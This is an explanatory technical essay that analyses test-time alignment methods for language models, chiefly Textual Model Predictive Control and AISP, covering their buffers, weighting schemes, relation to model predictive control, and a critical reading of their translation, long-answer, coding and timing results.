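The planner returns the highest-scoring response from any round, so the final score can't be lower than that of the first response. A rewrite that scores poorly wastes computation but does no other harm. However, this guarantee covers only the score, so if the scorer rates a worse text highest, TMPC will return it.

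### The threshold and the scoring of pieces

If the threshold α is too high, the buffer stays empty and later rounds have nothing to build on, but if it is too low, every segment gets in. Plan2Align set α to 3 for long answers and 1 for translation. The unmodified model's long answers scored 2.95 on average, so a segment qualified if it scored about as well as a typical complete answer.

Adding 100 to every score would leave MPPI's weights unchanged but push every segment above the fixed threshold α. This matters in practice because a reward model trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt learns which response is better and by how much, but a score of 3 need not mean the same thing for a cooking question as for a legal one. With one fixed α, some prompts may therefore fill the buffer immediately while others leave it empty.

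The reward model also has to score text much shorter than the examples it was trained on. For long answers, Wang and colleagues trained it on 6,000 pairs of responses selected to be close to 1,024 tokens long, but Plan2Align used it to score segments of three sentences. ARGS has a similar problem with unfinished text. The problem is probably less severe for TMPC, because a group of complete sentences is easier to judge than text that stops mid-sentence. TMPC also scores each complete response before choosing which to return, so a misjudged segment can mislead the search but cannot determine the final choice by itself.

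### Subgoals in translation

In translation, a subgoal is a span of translated sentences paired with its source sentences. Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a three-sentence passage, dividing its first translation into spans A, B and C. Spans A and C score above the threshold and go into the buffer. Span B does not, so the next round has to translate the second sentence better while building on A and C.

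With invented scores, the buffer would develop like this:

| Span | First translation | Best version in the next round | Buffer afterwards (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, stored | 1.7 | keeps the old A |
| B | 0.4, not stored | 1.6 | stores the new B |
| C | 1.3, stored | 1.2 | keeps the old C |

The language model rewrites all three sentences instead of filling only the gap between A and C. In Wang and colleagues' example, the new translation words both B and C differently, so storing a span in the buffer doesn't protect it from change.

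The prompt contains the Chinese source, with the stored translations in brackets after the sentences they belong to. Its instructions, which call these translations rough references, are to refine and polish them, translate whatever is still missing, and keep everything in the original order. A model that follows these instructions is likely to change even a span that the scorer has approved.

If the new wording is worse, the buffer still holds the old one, and a later round can use it. But the planner has to return a complete response, and the best versions of A, B and C may never occur together in any response on its list. In the table, the ideal translation would need another rewrite to combine the old A, the new B and the old C.

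Wang and colleagues also show a prompt for a longer passage, from a Chinese novel in which an injured man wakes up in a small room. Two of its sentences are followed by matching English translations. A third English sentence, about a blonde girl in a white robe walking in, appears in the middle of a Chinese sentence about the furniture. Either the system put this translation in the wrong place or the published example contains a mistake. If the system misplaced it, the error would matter, because the prompt instructs the model to treat each bracketed translation as a version of the text before it.

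Different prompts again provide variety. One asks for a word-for-word translation, one for a precise and formal one, and one for a vivid one in a storyteller's style. In Plan2Align, the planner also randomly selects some of the stored spans instead of using them all, and selects one more each round as the buffer fills.

The buffer can hold only text the model has already generated. If none of the rollouts contains an acceptable translation of a difficult idiom, the buffer has no subgoal for it, and later rounds must attempt it without one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only amplify behaviour the model already has. The KL-regularised optimum has the same limit.

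### Subgoals in long answers

A long answer has no source text to match segments against, so a subgoal is a group of neighbouring sentences that scored well. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model writes three answers about the first Renaissance fair in the United States, and the planner divides each into three segments of a sentence or two. All nine segments score above the threshold and go into the buffer, so the next prompt depends on which ones the planner happens to draw.

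Wang and colleagues list three of the segments for the next round. The first states that the origin of these fairs is a matter of debate. The second repeats that sentence and adds one naming the fair held in Agoura Hills, California, in 1963. The third names the founders, Phyllis and Ron Patterson. The buffer rule compares only scores, so it doesn't prevent near-copies like the first two from taking up space that different material could use.

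The model then rewrites the whole answer. It copies the sentences about the debate and about Agoura Hills word for word and uses the description of the founders. It also adds claims that are not in any of the three listed segments, for example that the fair attracts thousands of visitors each year and inspired many others. The planner scores these additions for the first time as part of the complete new answer, and a preference model may well reward such details whether or not they are true.

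### Subgoals in programs

Programs are hard to divide into independent pieces, since a line that looks wrong may be fine once another line changes. Wang and colleagues therefore score programs with unit tests and treat any complete program that passes at least one test as a subgoal.

In one example, the task is to write a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. The model's first program checks only whether the number is itself a square, and it passes one of three tests. A later program adds a second check after this one and passes two tests, so it replaces the first program in the buffer, although it is still wrong.

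Passing a test is weak evidence that a program is on the right track. The number 5 is a difference of two squares (9 − 4), but 10 is not. The first program returns "no" for both, so it is right about 10 and wrong about 5. A program that always returned "no" would get the same results on these two numbers, and it would also qualify as a subgoal if the tests included one like 10.

The prompt for the next attempt contains a stored program, the number of tests it passes, and an instruction to consider why it might fail the others and write an improved version. The published template does not include the names of the failed tests or error messages, which would give the model more information. Wang and colleagues request a complete new program each time because they found changes to individual segments too brittle.

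The paper is inconsistent about what the buffer stores. Its description of the example has TMPC storing the system prompt, the general instruction that led to the program, but its description of the prompts refers to a buffer of programs. The second description is probably accurate, since the template contains a program.

For programs, TMPC stores, scores and rewrites the whole response as a single unit. The argument for medium-sized steps therefore does not apply to this task, and any gains must come from another source, such as test feedback or the memory of earlier attempts.

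### What Plan2Align did differently

Plan2Align was more closely tied to translation. Its starting point was that small language models often skip or add sentences when they translate a long passage. The system therefore had to match the translated sentences to the source sentences before scoring anything. One program split both texts into sentences and another, VecAlign, aligned them. If a sentence had no match, the system paired it with an empty string.

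The system then formed overlapping groups of three sentences (1 to 3, 2 to 4, and so on). This gave the scorer some context for each sentence, but most sentences ended up in three groups, possibly with three different translations.

Plan2Align handled the overlap in an extra step, assembling all the stored translations into one draft and having the language model revise it against the source. In the revised version of the method, this happened once per round, and only the merged translations and the first translation could become the final output. The rewrites only filled the buffer. Each translation therefore took one initial generation, nine rewrites and three merges, or 13 generations in total.

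The TMPC algorithm treats every rewrite as a candidate for the final output and has no merging step, which makes it simpler and lets it work the same way on all three tasks. But the paper includes a prompt for merging translations, so it is unclear whether the translation experiments used ten generations or a few more.

The explanation changed most. Plan2Align described the buffer as a store of good translations, needed because a high-scoring paragraph can contain poor sentences. TMPC describes the same store as a set of subgoals, and the method as a general answer to the problem of step size.

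### Is it model predictive control?

In MPC, an inner loop searches for a plan. An outer loop carries out the first part of each plan and moves the horizon forward before the next search, which is why engineers also call the method receding-horizon control.

TMPC has only the inner loop. Each round starts again from the prompt and produces the full text, so the horizon always ends in the same place. The planner never fixes an opening sentence before moving on to the next. In the Renaissance fair example, Wang and colleagues report that TMPC regenerated the entire answer from scratch.

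| | MPPI car controller | Predictive-Decoding | TMPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point of a round | the car's new position | the text committed so far | the original prompt and the buffer |
| Reach of a rollout | a few seconds | a few steps | the whole response |
| Use of the rollouts | weighted average | weighted random draw of one | threshold, then a prompt |
| What becomes fixed | the first command | the first step | nothing until the end |

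Wang and colleagues' project page describes a different procedure, in which TMPC samples rollouts for the next segment from the prompt and the partial output, then regenerates that segment using the buffer. This would be MPC in the strict sense if the planner also committed to each segment before moving on to the next. The published algorithm does not work this way because it has no partial output to continue from.

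They nevertheless describe the algorithm as a receding-horizon control loop, because the planner samples possible futures, scores them and plans again using what it has learned. This can fit the formal definition if the prompt and the buffer together count as the state, which does change from round to round. But the buffer changes because the planner has searched for longer, unlike a car's state, which changes because the car has moved. Storing a subgoal also commits the planner to much less than carrying out a command would, because the planner can replace any subgoal later.

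The link to MPPI is more convincing. Wang and colleagues describe their contribution as a function that combines several rollouts into one sequence of actions, which is what the weighted average does for the car. Sentences can't be averaged, so TMPC instead uses the threshold to give each segment a weight of one or zero, and the language model then combines the chosen segments into a text. AISP keeps the average and plans over a fixed window of tokens.

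The second stage of TMPC is less precise than MPPI, which uses a formula to set exactly how much each rollout contributes to the new plan. In TMPC, the language model may copy, rephrase or ignore any segment in the buffer, so a segment that barely passes the threshold can influence the next response as much as the best one.

Strictly speaking, TMPC is iterative refinement that saves pieces of text that scored well and passes them to the next round as examples. The most similar earlier method is *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, which passes on written criticism instead. TMPC also resembles evolutionary search, in which a program keeps the best candidates of each generation and combines their parts into new ones.

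This distinction affects how well TMPC addresses the argument that motivates it. Once Predictive-Decoding has committed to half of a text, it has to search only the other half, whereas TMPC still draws its rollouts from the space of all complete responses in every round. TMPC's search narrows only as far as the model follows the subgoals in its prompt, and the rewording of span C shows that the model follows them loosely.

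Rewriting everything also lets the planner repair an opening sentence based on how the text ends, which it could not do if it had already committed to the opening. However, the user sees nothing until the last round is over, whereas a planner that commits as it goes could display each sentence once it was final.

A strict version need not generate more text than TMPC. For an answer of ten segments, a planner that made three rollouts at each step, each up to three segments long, would generate 81 segments, or about eight complete answers, compared with TMPC's ten. But most of these rollouts would stop before the end of the answer, so the planner would need a scorer that could judge unfinished text reliably.

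## What the tests of Textual Model Predictive Control found

Wang and colleagues tested TMPC with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three tasks: translating Chinese fiction, writing long answers and writing short programs. They compared TMPC with methods including best-of-N, several forms of guided decoding, Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO), and copies of the same model trained on preference data.

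### The main rival

The written comments in TPO, which its developers presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, imitate the steps of a training loop. In *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, the language model first compares a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one, noting the strengths of the first and the weaknesses of the second. This comparison is the "textual loss". Given a second prompt, the model turns the comparison into instructions for revision, the "textual gradient". The model then writes new responses that follow the instructions, the reward model scores them, and they are saved for the next round. For the question about the first Renaissance fair, the model might note as a strength that one answer names the founders, then write instructions to include their names and shorten the introduction.

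Writing the advice takes extra calls to the model. In the version Wang and colleagues ran, each round of TPO needs five calls, two for the comparison and the instructions and three for new responses. Two rounds take ten calls, the same as TMPC on translation and long answers, so that is the even comparison. Four rounds take 20. The paper is inconsistent about how many rounds of TPO it used for long answers. The main text gives four, while an appendix gives two and explains that four ran out of memory.

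Using a model as small as 8 billion parameters may also put TPO at a disadvantage. TPO requires the model to diagnose what is wrong with a response and then act on that diagnosis, whereas TMPC only requires it to rewrite passages that already scored well.

### Literary translation

The translation test uses passages of Chinese fiction from a 2024 competition, each up to 1,024 tokens long, with translations into English, German and Russian. Wang and colleagues collected about 2,000 further passages per language and had Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o translate each one. They used an automatic metric, MetricX-24, to pick the best and worst of the three translations, and trained the reward model on these pairs. They graded the final translations with an adapted version of a different metric, COMET, which compares a translation with a human one. The planner therefore did not optimize for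 the metric used to grade its translations.

These are the results for English:

| System | Adapted COMET score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 84.36 |
| Best-of-60 | 90.97 |
| GPT-4o | 94.58 |
| TMPC | 94.62 |

TMPC did better than best-of-60 with about a sixth as many translations. In the other two languages it did not lead, as plain fine-tuning scored higher in German and TPO scored higher in Russian. The German result is an exception to the claim in Wang and colleagues' conference slides that TMPC outperforms training methods on this task.

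The training data explains the German result. GPT-4o had written the preferred translation for 1,814 of the 1,995 German training passages, so fine-tuning taught the small model to imitate a much larger one. TMPC's scorer learned from the same pairs, but its planner was limited to sentences that Llama could write by itself. The two approaches can also be combined. When Wang and colleagues applied Plan2Align, the earlier version of TMPC, to the fine-tuned model, its translations improved further.

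### Fewer missing sentences

Most of a ten-point gain probably comes from leaving out less of the source, rather than from better prose. The evaluation of Plan2Align matched the sentences of the translation to those of the source, scored each short stretch together with its context, and gave zero to any stretch that had no counterpart. A translation that skips a tenth of the text therefore loses about a tenth of its score, however good the rest is.

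For Plan2Align and some of its variants, Wang and colleagues also published the share of stretches without a counterpart. Dividing each score by the share that did have one gives the average for the matched text alone, in the last column here:

| System | Score | Without counterpart | Average for matched text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: Plan2Align, 1 round | 93.28 | 0.32% | 93.6 |
| English: Plan2Align, 3 rounds | 94.13 | 0.20% | 94.3 |
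| English: repeated rewriting, 1 round | 89.79 | 4.55% | 94.1 |
| English: repeated rewriting, 3 rounds | 83.92 | 10.70% | 94.0 |
| Russian: Plan2Align, annotated source | 80.58 | 12.83% | 92.4 |
| Russian: Plan2Align, separate draft | 91.23 | 1.49% | 92.6 |

In the "repeated rewriting" baseline, the model refines the best translation from the previous round. In English, the matched text scores about 94 in every row, so nearly all the difference between the systems comes from missing or added sentences. If the same holds for the unmodified model, its score of 84.36 means about one stretch of text in ten had no counterpart.

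The tie with GPT-4o therefore doesn't show that an 8-billion-parameter model with a planner writes English as well as GPT-4o. Both systems translate nearly the whole passage, and the metric barely separates translations that do. On the 2,000 English training passages, MetricX-24 rated GPT-4o's translation best in 1,269 cases and that of Llama without the planner in only 310.

The two Russian rows come from the same planner with different final prompts. In the first, the stored translations appear after the matching Chinese sentences. In the second, they form a separate draft for the model to revise. The second layout scored almost 11 points higher in Russian and about 12 points higher in German, but made almost no difference in English. TMPC's final scores of 91.5 in Russian and 91.7 in German are close to those of the second layout, which suggests that the later experiments still used a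 similar merging prompt.

Sampling alone should have dealt with random omissions. If the model skipped each sentence independently with a probability of 10 percent, only about 7 percent of its translations of a 25-sentence passage would be complete, but 60 attempts would include at least one complete translation 99 percent of the time. The actual best-of-60 score suggests about 3 percent of the text was still unmatched. Either Llama tends to skip the same sentences each time, or the reward model often fails to pick the complete version. If the reward model is at fault, scoring short aligned spans should help, because a missing sentence is much easier to detect in a span of three sentences than in a passage of 25.

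### How much the subgoals add

If omissions are the main problem, translating one sentence at a time should also solve most of it. Wang and colleagues ran two systems that work sentence by sentence. Tower-7B, a model specialised in translation, translated each sentence separately. Llama first translated the whole passage and then rewrote each sentence separately.

| System | English | German | Russian |
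|---|---|---|---|
| Tower-7B, sentence by sentence | 92.8 | 91.1 | 92.5 |
| Llama, rewriting each sentence | 92.7 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| Llama with TMPC | 94.6 | 91.7 | 91.5 |

The simple rewriting procedure gains about eight points in English, compared with TMPC's ten, and generates roughly two translations' worth of text instead of ten. TMPC leads it by 1.9 points in English, 0.7 in German and 1.1 in Russian. Tower-7B still scores higher than TMPC in Russian, where Llama is weak.

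The researchers attribute TMPC's lead to subgoals that can be shorter than a sentence or cross sentence boundaries. However, they set TMPC to divide each translation into three-sentence spans. The comparison therefore shows that rewriting a passage as a whole, with more attempts and a reward model, works better than rewriting its sentences in isolation. It provides less evidence about whether the planner discovers useful boundaries.

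Further rounds added little, and those after the third added nothing. Plan2Align's English score rose from 93.28 after one round to 94.13 after three, then fell to 93.95 after four and was 93.97 after five. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing number of stored translations in the prompt, which overlap and may confuse a small model. That is plausible, but a drop of less than 0.2 points is too small to need an explanation.

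The score for repeated rewriting fell much more clearly, from 89.79 after one round to 84.48 after six. The model kept dropping sentences, and nothing in the loop restored them. This is the best numerical evidence for keeping a buffer. It is weaker evidence for storing pieces of translations, because keeping the best complete translation from any round could also have avoided much of the decline.

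### Long answers

To test TMPC on long answers, Wang and colleagues used prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an assistant in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. They selected prompts whose preferred response was long. TMPC's average reward rose from 4.359 after one round to 4.533 after two and 4.595 after three.

Some increase is inevitable because the planner has more responses to choose from after each round: four after the first, seven after the second and ten after the third. If the responses were independent samples whose scores had a standard deviation of half a point, choosing the best of seven instead of four would raise the average by about 0.16, and going from seven to ten would add another 0.09. The observed increases of 0.17 and 0.06 are similar to what best-of-N would produce, so they can't by themselves show that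 the subgoals helped. The earlier result that Plan2Align scored above best-of-10 is better evidence that they did.

Performance was not very sensitive to the settings. The researchers say that changing the buffer size or segment length lowers the score by less than 0.1, although their table includes a drop from 4.595 to 4.482. A weaker or noisier reward model also lowered the score somewhat.

The threshold for this task was 4, below the average score of the final answers, so everything may often pass, as it did with the answers about the Renaissance fair. When everything passes, the reward model has no influence until it compares the complete responses, unless the buffer is full and has to drop its worst segments.

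Reward is also a generous measure here, because the model that scores the answers also guided the search. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4, which was not used in the search, rate answers from different methods in pairs. Its instructions cover harmlessness and helpfulness, and mention the level of detail twice. This favours TMPC, which requests a more detailed version in every round. GPT-4 may also overlook false details, as the reward model may.

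Although the two Hs in HH-RLHF stand for "helpful" and "harmless", the researchers did not test adversarial prompts or clearly harmful requests. A higher reward on long answers to mostly ordinary questions is little evidence that TMPC makes a model better at refusing dangerous ones, or that the refusals would hold up against a user trying to get around them.

### Programs

On MBPP, the set of short Python problems, TMPC had a pass rate of 61 percent, compared with 48 percent for TPO. This is the clearest lead in the three experiments. The scorer is also the most trustworthy of the three, because running a program gives a definite result.

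But the tests that grade the final program also guided the search. A pass rate on MBPP normally measures one attempt per problem. TMPC writes up to 16 programs, counts how many tests each one passes, and submits the best. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in 16 attempts about 81 percent of the time, with no planning. DeepSeek Coder's results on HumanEval without TMPC also rose sharply when a success on any of ten attempts counted.

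TMPC's 61 percent is therefore comparable only to the results of methods that can also use the tests to choose among many attempts, not to published pass rates for other models. Even among those methods, the number of attempts matters. At four rounds of five calls, TPO makes 20 calls, but only 12 of them produce programs. With the same 10 percent chance per attempt, 12 independent attempts would succeed 72 percent of the time, nine points less than 16 attempts would. Real attempts are not independent and real problems vary in difficulty, so this doesn't account for the whole 13-point gap, but it could explain part of it.

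A method like this is useful to a programmer who has written the tests first and wants a program that passes them, whether it takes one attempt or 16. But a program can pass the few tests available and still fail on other inputs, and an experiment that grades with the same tests cannot detect this. Holding back some tests for the final grade would have measured how often it happens.

### The guided-decoding baselines

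Several guided-decoding methods scored far below the model they were supposed to improve. ARGS did so on long answers in the tests of Plan2Align. In the translation tests, one of its German translations repeated the same phrases until it hit the length limit. RAIN, a 2024 method that generates text, evaluates it and goes back if the evaluation is poor, produced a Russian translation that Wang and colleagues describe as nonsensical.

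The curse of horizon may partly explain ARGS's failure, as the researchers argue, since an early mistake affects every later token. But unsuitable settings could make a good method fail in the same way. ARGS adds 1.5 times the reward to the language model's own score for each candidate token, so a reward difference of 2 is enough to select a token that is 20 times less likely than another under the language model. Wang and colleagues kept the weight of 1.5 from the original ARGS but used their own reward model. If the new model's scores are more widely spread, or erratic on unfinished sentences, the same weight could easily cause ARGS to pass over words that grammar requires.

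RAIN was at a disadvantage for a different reason: it has no reward model and instead uses the language model to rate the accuracy of its own translations. The researchers chose RAIN's search settings so that it generated about as much text as TMPC, roughly 13,400 tokens per translation, which made the comparison fair in computation. But TMPC used a scorer trained on thousands of comparisons, while RAIN relied on ratings from an 8-billion-parameter model that often leaves out sentences. The test against GenARM was more even, because the researchers trained its token-level reward model on the same preference data as TMPC's scorer.

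Beating a baseline that makes the model worse than doing nothing shows that TMPC avoids a failure, but it is weak evidence that medium-sized steps are generally better than small ones. The comparisons with best-of-N, TPO and sentence-by-sentence translation are much more informative, and TMPC's lead over those is smaller.

### Time per answer

Wang and colleagues also measured how long each method takes to produce one long answer. One of the methods is RE-Control, which adjusts the model's hidden states instead of searching over text.

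| Method | Seconds per answer | Relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 8 | 1 |
| GenARM | 16 | different hardware |
| RE-Control | 40 | 5 |
| TPO, 2 rounds | 90 | 11 |
| TMPC, 3 rounds | 108 | 14 |
| TPO, 4 rounds | 148 | 19 |
| ARGS | 363 | 45 |
| RAIN | 1,930 | 241 |

GenARM needed more memory than the other methods, so it ran on an H200, a far more powerful processor than the RTX 6000 Ada they used. The researchers say the hardware is a main reason for GenARM's short time, so the table doesn't show whether it would be faster than TMPC on the same hardware, or by how much. Four rounds of TPO needed two processors.

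With the same number of model calls, TPO took 90 seconds and TMPC took 108. Wang and colleagues argue that TMPC is still the better tradeoff because it reaches higher quality with a similar amount of compute. They removed vLLM, a library that speeds up text generation, from TPO's code, partly to make the times comparable. An operator would normally use such a library, so the reported times are longer than they would be in normal use.

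The three responses in each round of TMPC don't depend on each other, so a system with enough memory could generate them at the same time. The rounds have to run in order, so with an initial response and three rounds, the wait can't fall much below the time for four responses, or about 32 seconds on this hardware. Best-of-N doesn't have this limit because all its samples can run in parallel. Even if generated one after another, 13 plain samples would fit into TMPC's 108 seconds, with a few seconds left to score them.

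Translation took longer. Plan2Align took 311 seconds to translate an average passage into English, compared with 1,686 for ARGS and 4,639 for RAIN. A publisher could accept five minutes for a page of a novel, but that is far too slow for a live conversation.

### Other models and later work

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to larger models, because every experiment improved the same small model from 2024. The translation gains are the least likely to transfer, since GPT-4o scored 94.58 without any planning, which leaves a planner almost nothing to improve by this measure. The programming gains are more likely to transfer, because even a strong model fails some tests on a hard problem, and a second attempt that starts from a nearly correct program may succeed.

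Later work has also extended TPO in a way that resembles TMPC. In *Textual Self-Attention Network*, Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe a method that, like TPO, revises a response through written feedback, but draws on several candidates at once. They report that three rounds of revision made a fine-tuned model outperform Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and that the method beat the leading earlier method for test-time alignment. These results support the idea that a rewrite should combine the strengths of several responses, but they don't test TMPC's way of doing so, which uses a threshold and a buffer of scored pieces.

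## Searching by adding noise to the model's last layer

TMPC relies on the language model to combine the good parts of several rollouts, whereas adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP) combines them using MPPI's weighted average. At each token, AISP adds a small perturbation to the pre-logit, the model's last hidden state, and it searches for the perturbations that lead to high-scoring responses.

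Kanai and colleagues posted the method, AISP, in October 2025. Their February 2026 revision is titled *Test-Time Alignment of LLMs via Sampling-Based Optimal Control in pre-logit space*. AISP doesn't train any model, and it uses a reward model to score only finished responses. But AISP needs access to the language model's hidden states, so only people who run the model themselves can use it.

### One round of the search

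In Llama-3-8B, each pre-logit consists of 4,096 numbers. A noise sequence has one vector of that length for each of the first τ tokens of the response, and later tokens get no noise. AISP keeps a mean noise sequence, which starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. The planner draws n noise sequences from a bell-shaped distribution around the current mean.
2. For each sequence, the language model writes a complete response. At each position, the system adds that position's noise to the pre-logit before computing the next-token scores.
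3. The reward model scores the n responses.
4. The planner averages the n noise sequences, giving most of the weight to those with high scores. This average becomes the new mean.

After κ rounds, AISP returns the highest-scoring response from any round. Kanai and colleagues used 32 rounds of 32 responses, or 1,024 in total.

The model always picks the token with the highest score, so without noise all 32 responses would be identical. The researchers found that AISP performed worse when tokens were also drawn at random, probably because a lucky draw could produce a high reward and the average would then reinforce noise that hadn't caused it.

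Noise changes a token only if it raises another token's score above the favourite's. It shifts the gap between any two tokens' scores by a random amount. If that amount has a standard deviation of 1, a token that trails by 0.5 overtakes the favourite 31 percent of the time, but one that trails by 3 does so only about once in 740 attempts. The noise therefore mostly affects places where the top scores were close. Even if it changed each early token with a probability of only 10 percent, independently of the others, 88 percent of responses would have at least one change within the first 20 tokens, and the rest of the text would continue from a different beginning.

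### The objective and the weights

Let U be the mean noise sequence, with one vector uₜ per position, and let V be a noise sequence drawn around U with variance σ². The response that V produces is y(V). AISP looks for the U that will

maximise (average of r(x, y(V))) − λ · KL(Q ‖ P),

where Q is the distribution of noise around U and P is the distribution of noise around zero. For two bell-shaped distributions with the same variance, the divergence has a simple form:

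KL(Q ‖ P) = (‖u₁‖² + ‖u₂‖² + … + ‖u_τ‖²) / 2σ².

The penalty is thus proportional to the squared length of the average push. The objective has the same form as the KL-regularised objective for text, and its ideal distribution is again the base distribution multiplied by exp(r/λ). Here, though, the base distribution is a bell curve over noise, which is easy to sample from and evaluate. However, P describes a model that picks its highest-scoring token after a random disturbance, so the penalty doesn't directly measure the distance from the model's normal sampling distribution.

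In the first round, the weights are the same as in MPPI. From the second round on, the planner draws its samples around a mean that has already moved, so the samples over-represent that direction. The weights correct for this:

weight of sequence i ∝ exp( rᵢ/λ − ((1 − α)/σ²) · Σₜ ûₜ·vᵢₜ ).

Here rᵢ is the reward of the response, ûₜ is the current mean at position t, and vᵢₜ is the noise that sequence i added there. The product ûₜ·vᵢₜ is large when a sample goes further in the direction the mean has already taken, so the second term lowers that sample's weight. The setting α, between 0 and 1, weakens this penalty. After scaling the weights to add up to one, the planner updates the mean at each position:

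new ûₜ = w₁·v₁ₜ + w₂·v₂ₜ + … + wₙ·vₙₜ.

Suppose the noise is a single number. The planner tries perturbations of −1, 0 and 2, which produce responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 4. With λ = 1 and a starting mean of 0, the penalty term is zero and the weights match those in the car example: 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The new mean is −0.04 + 0 + 1.69, or about 1.65.

Suppose the next round draws the same noise around a mean of 1.65, giving perturbations of 0.65, 1.65 and 3.65, and all three responses get the same reward. With σ² = 1 and the full penalty (α = 0), the mean falls to about 0.83, because the rewards are equal and the penalty favors perturbations closer to zero. With α = 0.9999, the three weights are almost equal, and the mean rises to 1.98 only because this draw of noise happened to average above zero.

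AISP's tuned settings are close to the second case, with α between 0.999 and 0.99999. In plain MPPI, λ controls both how strongly the weights favour the best samples and how large the penalty is for moving the mean. Williams and colleagues separated these two effects for their car, and Kanai and colleagues adopted their technique.

By a rough estimate, the full penalty would be unusable here because it would overwhelm the rewards. If one sample gets nearly all the weight in the first round, its noise becomes the mean. With 100 tokens of 4,096 numbers each, the penalty term then varies between samples by about 640, the square root of 409,600. A reward difference of 3 points at λ = 0.3 contributes only 10. At α = 0.9999, the variation in the penalty term shrinks to 0.06, so the penalty has almost no effect.

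### Best-of-N as a limiting case

In the example, lowering λ to 0.1 puts the new mean at 2.00, the perturbation with the highest reward. Reusing that noise reproduces the same response because nothing else in the generation is random. Kanai and colleagues therefore prove that AISP with a single round becomes best-of-N as λ approaches zero. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

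This version of best-of-N generates its candidates by adding noise centered on zero instead of drawing tokens at random. In the published algorithm, λ doesn't have to be small, because AISP returns the best response it has generated and never produces one from the final mean. With a single round, the weights therefore have no effect on the result.

With several rounds, a tiny λ gives a simple hill climb rather than best-of-N, because each round centres its noise on the winner of the previous round. Kanai and colleagues found that with a small λ the average reward of each round's responses did not rise, although the best response still scored higher than best-of-N at every λ they tried. With a larger λ, the average rose faster, so the planner was improving the whole distribution of responses.

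### What the bell curve makes possible

The update is this simple because the distribution is bell-shaped (Gaussian), so the planner only has to estimate an average, as the car controller does. The tutorial *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) says a key advantage of MPPI is that one round of sampling and averaging finds the Gaussian closest to the ideal distribution. A more flexible distribution would need its own model, and training one would defeat the purpose of AISP.

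The result is exact only if the average is exact. Williams and colleagues warn that too few samples can make the search look stuck at a local optimum. AISP averages only 32 samples, while 100 tokens of noise contain about 400,000 numbers. Each new mean is a mixture of those 32 sequences, so AISP repeats the estimate to find useful changes that none of them contains.

Kanai and colleagues also connect the assumption to the model's final layer. If the pre-logits that precede each token followed a Gaussian, with a different centre for each token but the same spread, Bayes' theorem would give exactly the softmax formula that language models use. This makes the assumption natural but doesn't prove it, since other distributions lead to the same formula. The argument also concerns how pre-logits vary across many texts, whereas AISP's efficiency depends on whether the noise sequences that lead to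 good responses form a single cluster. If two quite different openings both work, averaging their noise sequences may produce neither. The researchers acknowledge that AISP becomes less efficient when the ideal distribution is far from Gaussian, and that independent noise at each token misses connections between tokens.

Another difficulty is that the noise is tied to a token's position, regardless of the text there. The first token's noise always acts on the same pre-logit, because every response starts from the same prompt. By the thirtieth token, one response may be listing ingredients while another is still greeting the user, and noise that improved the first may not help the second. The average should therefore be most informative about the opening of the response.

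### Why the window stays fixed

Ordinary MPPI moves its window forward after each command, as the controller in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does. For text, this would mean fixing the first token after each round. AISP instead starts every round at the first token and fixes no tokens until the end. Kanai and colleagues argue that fixing the beginning of a response makes the remaining candidates less diverse, while a fixed window lets the planner keep exploring a large space of responses.

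A moving window would also take more computation. If the planner committed to one token per round in a 128-token response, and finished 32 rollouts each round so that the reward model could score them, it would generate the equivalent of about 2,000 complete responses, twice as many as AISP generates.

But the loss of diversity also makes committing useful. Predictive-Decoding fixes a step so that its next rollouts all explore what can follow it. If AISP committed to an opening, all its rollouts would have the same text up to the window, so the noise at the next few positions would act on similar pre-logits and the average would make more sense.

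Blockwise best-of-N, introduced by Mudgal and colleagues, is evidence for committing to each block of text before generating the next. It samples several versions of a block, keeps the best, and continues from there. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and distance from the base model with a tenth as many samples as ordinary best-of-N. However, it needs a value function, which is trained to estimate the final score of an unfinished text, and AISP was designed to avoid needing one.

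More varied candidates are also not always better. *GTS* (2026) describes experiments with models that reason in hidden vectors before writing an answer. Plain Gaussian noise often produced more distinct answers than a trained noise generator, but its answers were no more likely to include a correct one. Those models and tasks differ from AISP's, so the result is only a caution against treating diversity as a goal in itself.

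Like TMPC, AISP has no moving window, so it is not MPC in the strict sense. It resembles general-purpose search methods such as the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples candidates and moves its sampling distribution towards the best ones. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization* (2026) places MPPI in the same family and notes that theoretical analysis of MPPI remains limited. The convergence results it cites include some for quadratic problems, which are far simpler than text generation.

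### Results against best-of-N

Kanai and colleagues tested three small models on 1,000 prompts from SHP, a collection of questions and answers from Reddit, and 1,000 from HH-RLHF. Responses could be at most 128 tokens long. Two reward models, UltraRM and Eurus, guided the search in separate experiments, but UltraRM graded the final responses in both. These are the average rewards on SHP, where higher (less negative) is better and every method generated 1,024 responses per prompt:

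| Model and guiding scorer | Best-of-N, ordinary sampling | Best-of-N, noise around zero | AISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraRM | −2.38 | −2.30 | −1.39 |
| Vicuna-7B, UltraRM | −1.78 | −1.94 | −1.46 |
| Gemma-3-4B, UltraRM | −3.43 | −3.29 | −2.39 |
| Llama-3-8B, Eurus | −6.42 | −7.22 | −6.17 |
| Vicuna-7B, Eurus | −3.83 | −4.09 | −3.72 |
| Gemma-3-4B, Eurus | −6.45 | −6.30 | −5.78 |

AISP has the highest reward in every row. The method in the middle column is the most useful comparison because it uses the same kind of noise but doesn't move the mean. When UltraRM guided the search, the two versions of best-of-N scored within 0.2 points of each other, so nearly all of AISP's lead came from moving the mean.

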